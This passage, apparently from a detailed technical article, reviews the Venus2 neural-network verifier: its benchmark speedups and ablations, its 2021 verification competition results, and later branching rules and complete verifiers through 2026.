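OSIP took about 100 to 200 times as long. It reduced the width by two thirds on the four-layer classifier but by only 1% on the six-layer one. On the collision-avoidance networks, OSIP roughly halved the average width, but its bounds alone proved only three of the 186 properties, compared with ten for the smallest-area rule. In a complete verifier, Gurobi can still settle the properties that the bounds leave open. Spending ten seconds or more on bounds is then worthwhile only if it saves Gurobi at least as much time, which is more likely for hard queries than for easy ones.

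### Later development

The source code of Venus2 is public, and a separate repository holds the version from the 2021 competition. SAIL, the Imperial College laboratory that develops Venus, refers users to the 2020 and 2021 papers in its list of tools, *Software*, which includes no later version.

Kouvaros and Lomuscio have continued to work on bound propagation. *Dynamic Back-Substitution in Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (Kouvaros, Brückner and colleagues, 2025) presents a faster way to compute the same bounds. Back-substitution expresses a neuron's bounds in terms of the previous layer, then the layer before that, and so on back to the network's inputs. This gives tight bounds but takes a lot of computation. The new method uses a faster estimate along the way to check whether a neuron is already certain to be stable, and if so skips the remaining steps for that neuron.

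Kouvaros and colleagues list MILP-based verifiers, including the 2021 one, among the tools that use this kind of bound propagation as a subroutine. The new method reduced the time by up to 40% on large image classifiers but made little or no difference on small networks.

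## Reported speedups, the 2021 competition and later verifiers

*Towards Scalable Complete Verification of Relu Neural Networks via Dependency-based Branching* compares Venus2 with seven other complete verifiers on 336 problems. Of these, 186 are safety properties of the collision-avoidance networks. The other 150 test whether a digit classifier is robust around a given image, with one problem for each combination of 25 images, two perturbation radii (0.02 and 0.05) and three classifiers. The classifiers have two, four and six layers of 256 neurons. Kouvaros and Lomuscio ran the comparison on a four-core desktop computer, with a limit of 30 minutes per problem.

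Venus2 solved all 336 problems, in 96.6 seconds on average. The runner-up, nnenum from Stony Brook University, solved 293, in 237.0 seconds on average. It computes a set containing every value a layer can produce, passes this set to the next layer, and splits it on a neuron's state where a rough approximation is not enough.

Kouvaros and Lomuscio describe this result as a 145% faster average solve time and 13% more problems solved. nnenum took 145% more time than Venus2 (237.0/96.6 ≈ 2.45), so Venus2 took 59% less time. Venus2 solved 43 more problems than nnenum, which is 13% of all 336 problems but 14.7% of the 293 that nnenum solved.

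The table shows the number of problems solved and the mean time in seconds for Venus2 and three of its rivals:

| Problems | Venus2 | nnenum | VeriNet | Venus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance (186) | 186; 11.3 | 186; 1.8 | no result | 184; 123.3 |
| 2 layers, radius 0.02 (25) | 25; 0.3 | 25; 1.7 | 25; 50.1 | 25; 0.6 |
| 2 layers, radius 0.05 (25) | 25; 2.8 | 25; 19.1 | 22; 216.0 | 25; 5.5 |
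| 4 layers, radius 0.02 (25) | 25; 4.3 | 24; 96.5 | 20; 360.1 | 24; 83.6 |
| 4 layers, radius 0.05 (25) | 25; 383.1 | 6; 1,267.8 | 15; 1,080.2 | 3; 1,603.1 |
| 6 layers, radius 0.02 (25) | 25; 120.9 | 21; 293.0 | 16; 648.1 | 9; 1,112.2 |
| 6 layers, radius 0.05 (25) | 25; 605.7 | 6; 1,270.9 | 8; 1,237.9 | 3; 1,595.0 |

The averages count each unsolved problem as 1,800 seconds, so a tool that solved none of the 25 problems in a table row has an average of exactly 1,800. A problem that would have taken ten hours counts the same as one that would have taken 31 minutes, so the averages may understate the lead of a tool that solves everything. The averages in nnenum's two hardest rows are too low to fit this rule, since 19 timeouts alone would give an average of 1,368 seconds. Some of its runs may have ended early.

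The published overall averages also differ slightly from those calculated from the rows, which are 89.4 seconds for Venus2 and 220.4 for nnenum. The calculated ratio, 2.47, is almost the same as the published one. Several other tools' totals do not match their rows either.

Both tools spent more than 80% of their total time on only 50 problems, those with a radius of 0.05 on the four-layer and six-layer classifiers. Venus2 solved all 50, VeriNet solved 23 and nnenum solved 12. On the collision-avoidance networks, nnenum solved as many problems as Venus2 and was six times as fast. The 145% figure therefore mainly describes hard robustness problems, which require a lot of splitting.

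Within 100 seconds, nnenum and VeriNet each solved more digit problems than Venus2. Kouvaros and Lomuscio attribute this to the time Venus2 spends on dependency graphs and MILP encodings.

### Which parts of Venus2 account for the speedup

Kouvaros and Lomuscio also ran Venus2 with one feature changed at a time, on the digit classifiers at a radius of 0.05. The table again gives problems solved out of 25 and mean time in seconds:

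| Version of Venus2 | 2 layers | 4 layers | 6 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 25; 2.8 | 25; 383.1 | 25; 605.7 |
| Random choice of neuron | 25; 4.3 | 23; 712.1 | 18; 1,105.4 |
| No iterative branching | 25; 6.6 | 24; 471.5 | 17; 1,096.9 |
| One thread | 25; 6.0 | 24; 501.3 | 21; 1,154.4 |

Choosing neurons by dependency degree helped. On the six-layer classifier, choosing them at random took 82% longer than choosing by degree and left seven of the 25 problems unsolved. But Venus, which leaves all the splitting to Gurobi, solved only three, so Venus2 kept most of its improvement over Venus even when it split on random neurons. Dividing the problem before calling Gurobi seems to matter more than the choice of neuron, unless other differences between the two programs explain the improvement. Dependencies may still have helped the random version, because Kouvaros and Lomuscio do not say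 whether it also fixed the neurons that depend on the chosen one.

Without iterative branching, Venus2 could always use an up-to-date graph, but it took about as long on the six-layer classifier as it did with random choice. The better choices saved no more time than it took to build the additional graphs.

Running several threads roughly halved the time on the six-layer classifier, but this can't explain Venus2's lead over Venus, because Venus2 solved 21 problems on one thread while Venus solved three using several threads. For the four-layer classifier, the published slowdowns of 48% for random choice and 4.40% for one thread are wrong. The times in the table give 86% and 31%.

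The branching depth and the threshold for starting to branch worked best at intermediate values. With too few levels of splits, the method has little effect, and with too many, it has to split on neurons that few others depend on. Kouvaros and Lomuscio tested these settings on some of the same problems they used to compare the tools, so Venus2 may do somewhat less well on networks it has not been tuned for.

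### The 2021 competition

In the 2021 verification competition, the organisers ran all the tools on rented machines of about equal cost. Venus2 entered three of the nine benchmarks and came seventh overall with 189.2 points, against 779.7 for the winner, α,β-CROWN. Each benchmark was worth up to 100 points, so a tool that entered only three could score at most 300. The scores that Bak and colleagues report for those three benchmarks alone would put Venus2 fifth, so entering few benchmarks explains only part of its overall placing.

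On the collision-avoidance networks, Venus2 solved 184 of the 186 problems within the 116-second limit, one fewer than the best tools. It was among the fastest on some of the harder problems. For one property, it took 10.5 seconds, while nnenum took 6.4, α,β-CROWN took 64.8 and several other tools timed out. On a benchmark of database-indexing networks, it solved 35 problems but lost 100 points for an answer that no other tool gave. The organisers did not require counterexamples that year, so they could not be certain which tool was right.

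The third benchmark used the same three digit classifiers as the 2021 paper, with 15 images and radii of 0.03 and 0.05. The time limit was two minutes for the two-layer classifier and five minutes for the others.

| Tool | Hardware | Properties proved | Properties refuted | Solved, of 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | GPU | 49 | 21 | 70 |
| VeriNet | CPU | 39 | 21 | 60 |
| Debona | CPU | 37 | 22 | 59 |
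| OVAL | GPU | 37 | 21 | 58 |
| ERAN | GPU | 34 | 22 | 56 |
| Marabou | CPU | 35 | 19 | 54 |
| Venus2 | CPU | 31 | 16 | 47 |
| nnenum | CPU | 35 | 12 | 47 |

The shorter limits probably explain why Venus2 was no longer ahead of nnenum. In the paper, Venus2 took more than six minutes on average for the hardest four-layer problems and ten minutes for the hardest six-layer ones. Being able to finish such problems doesn't help if the organisers stop the tool after five minutes. But every tool had the same limits, and six tools solved more problems than Venus2.

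Fixed start-up time had little effect on Venus2's result in the 2021 competition, because the organisers measured each tool's start-up time on tiny networks and subtracted it. For Venus2 this was 1.7 seconds. The time spent building dependency graphs still counted, but on easy problems it mostly affected the small bonus for speed.

GPU use better explains the lead of α,β-CROWN, a verifier developed by a team from Carnegie Mellon and three other universities. It includes the splits directly in bound propagation and computes bounds for many sub-problems at once on a GPU. For the digit classifiers, it also used Gurobi, but only to tighten the bounds of individual neurons before the search. Bak and colleagues observe that the tools running on GPUs generally did better. Kouvaros and Lomuscio's comparison included neither α,β-CROWN nor OVAL, a GPU-based verifier from Oxford.

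VeriNet and Debona, however, beat Venus2 without using a GPU. VeriNet's entry included DEEPSPLIT, the rule that estimates how much a split would improve later neurons' relaxations. The paper apparently used an older VeriNet in its comparison, since it reports no VeriNet result for the collision-avoidance networks. Henriksen and Lomuscio explain that the 2020 version did not support those networks' properties. Marabou, which solved none of the 50 hardest digit problems in the paper, had also improved. Its competition entry combined a MILP encoding with a new search procedure and solved seven more problems than Venus2. The lead reported in the paper was therefore partly over older versions of these verifiers.

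Venus2 was also weak at finding counterexamples. It refuted 16 properties, while five of the other tools refuted 21 or 22. VeriNet, ERAN and OVAL search directly for inputs that violate the property, for example by following the network's gradient. The competition description of Venus2 includes no such search, so Venus2 probably had to rely on Gurobi to find a violating input.

### Later branching rules

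*Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also chooses splits by how many neurons they make stable, but it tries out possible splits before choosing one. Its version for Marabou first selects ten neurons whose bounds leave their states especially uncertain. For each, it simulates the active and the inactive case, propagates the bounds, and simulates one more split in each case. It then counts how many neurons have become stable.

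If a split fixes a neurons in one case and b in the other, its score is

ab/(a + b + 1).

A split that fixes nine neurons in one case and one in the other scores about 0.8, while a split that fixes five in each scores about 2.3. The dependency degree adds the two numbers, so it would rank these splits equally. For the simulated second splits, the same formula combines the scores of the cases, starting from the bottom of the search tree.

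This removes the degree's bias towards uneven splits, but it can undervalue them instead. A split that fixes ten neurons in one case and none in the other removes almost half of the remaining patterns, yet it scores 0, the same as a split that fixes nothing.

Lookahead also counts effects that a dependency graph can miss, because it recomputes the bounds of all neurons together instead of testing them in pairs. This takes more time per candidate, so Davis and colleagues use it only for the first five levels of the search and then return to a cheaper rule. They tested it with two such rules: BaBSR, which estimates how much a split would improve the output bound, and pseudo-impact, which estimates how much each neuron contributes to violations of the ReLU constraints in the current candidate solution. The table shows how many of 500 problems Marabou solved within 30 minutes for digit classifiers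 of the same sizes as those in the 2021 paper:

| Classifier | BaBSR | BaBSR with lookahead | Pseudo-impact | Pseudo-impact with lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers of 256 | 370 | 369 | 405 | 407 |
| 4 layers of 256 | 281 | 286 | 298 | 295 |
| 6 layers of 256 | 248 | 254 | 240 | 240 |

Over all 1,500 problems, adding lookahead solved ten more problems with BaBSR and one fewer with pseudo-impact. Lookahead helped more on other benchmarks. On one whose properties concern patterns of neuron states, it raised the number of problems Marabou solved with BaBSR from 30 to 47. The time spent choosing splits again mattered most on easy problems. With lookahead, the solving time for one easy problem rose from 0.22 to 2.48 seconds, while the time for a hard one fell from 538 to 66 seconds.

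Davis and colleagues also added lookahead to α,β-CROWN, where they scored splits by changes in the bounds instead of by the number of fixed neurons. On problems that needed splitting, the average time fell by 8% to 22%, depending on the network, and the verifier solved two more problems. α,β-CROWN normally uses filtered smart branching, which already looks ahead by simulating one split per candidate. Davis and colleagues suggest that future versions could use dependencies between neurons to rule out more cases.

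*Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) describes another recent rule. It starts from the input at which the relaxed network appears to violate the property. If the real network does not violate the property there, the relaxation must be too loose at that input. The rule then chooses the neuron whose error at that input, weighted by the neuron's influence on the output, is largest, regardless of how many neurons the split fixes.

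This rule can favour a neuron with a narrow range. In their example, one neuron's pre-activation ranges from −2 to 18 and another's from −4 to 4. At the false counterexample, the first has a pre-activation of 8 and an error of 1, while the second has a pre-activation of 0 and an error of 2. If both have the same influence on the output, the rule splits on the second.

Li and colleagues tested the rule in α,β-CROWN with mixed results. Compared with BaBSR, it cut the mean number of branches from 1,699 to 8 and the time from 9.8 to 7.1 seconds on one image classifier. But the mean time rose on two of the four networks. On one of these, the rule was usually faster but needed very large search trees for a few hard problems.

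### Learning from solved sub-problems

A dependency rules out one combination of states for two neurons. Newer methods rule out combinations of any size, using sub-problems that the search has already solved. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (Zhou, Brix and colleagues, 2024) adds this technique to α,β-CROWN. If the verifier has proved the property for all inputs that make two neurons inactive, it adds the constraint δ₁ + δ₂ ≥ 1 so that other sub-problems can skip this combination. Unlike a dependency, the constraint may exclude states that real inputs produce, which is safe because the verifier has already proved the property for those inputs.

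Zhou and colleagues developed these constraints because an earlier version of α,β-CROWN took its cuts from a MILP solver, which may not return any before the time limit if the network is large. Venus2 may have the same problem because it relies on Gurobi.

In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) reuse such combinations in later queries. For example, to find the largest radius at which a classifier is robust, a verifier has to test several radii for the same image. Any combination it has ruled out for a larger radius is also ruled out for a smaller one. On the two-layer digit classifier from the 2021 competition, reusing combinations made Marabou 1.35 times as fast and increased the number of images for which it found the radius in time from 160 to 185 out of 1,000. Marabou was 1.92 times as fast on a spacecraft-docking task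 that repeatedly divides the set of inputs.

### Complete verifiers in 2025 and 2026

α,β-CROWN also won the two most recent competitions. In 2025, NeuralSAT came second, PyRAT third and nnenum sixth of seven, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. In 2026, when 13 tools took part, PyRAT was third again, NeuralSAT fourth and nnenum eleventh. Venus2 did not take part in either year.

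The verifier vibecheck took second place in the 2026 competition. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook created it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. It combines bound propagation and MILP solving with a GPU-based branch-and-bound search. α,β-CROWN also still uses MILP solvers for smaller networks, together with tight bounds from its own bound propagation.

Overall rankings still depend heavily on how many kinds of network a tool supports. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic program that searches for counterexamples and then tries bound propagation without splitting, came ninth in 2026, two places above nnenum. SuperSimple entered every benchmark, while nnenum entered 12.

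Bright, by Max Peeperkorn and Elena Botoeva, is the 2026 entry closest in design to Venus2. Botoeva also helped develop the original Venus. Ladner and colleagues describe Bright as a branch-and-bound verifier that computes bounds on a GPU, lets researchers add their own branching rules, and can pass sub-problems to a MILP solver. Bright, which is still under development, came seventh.
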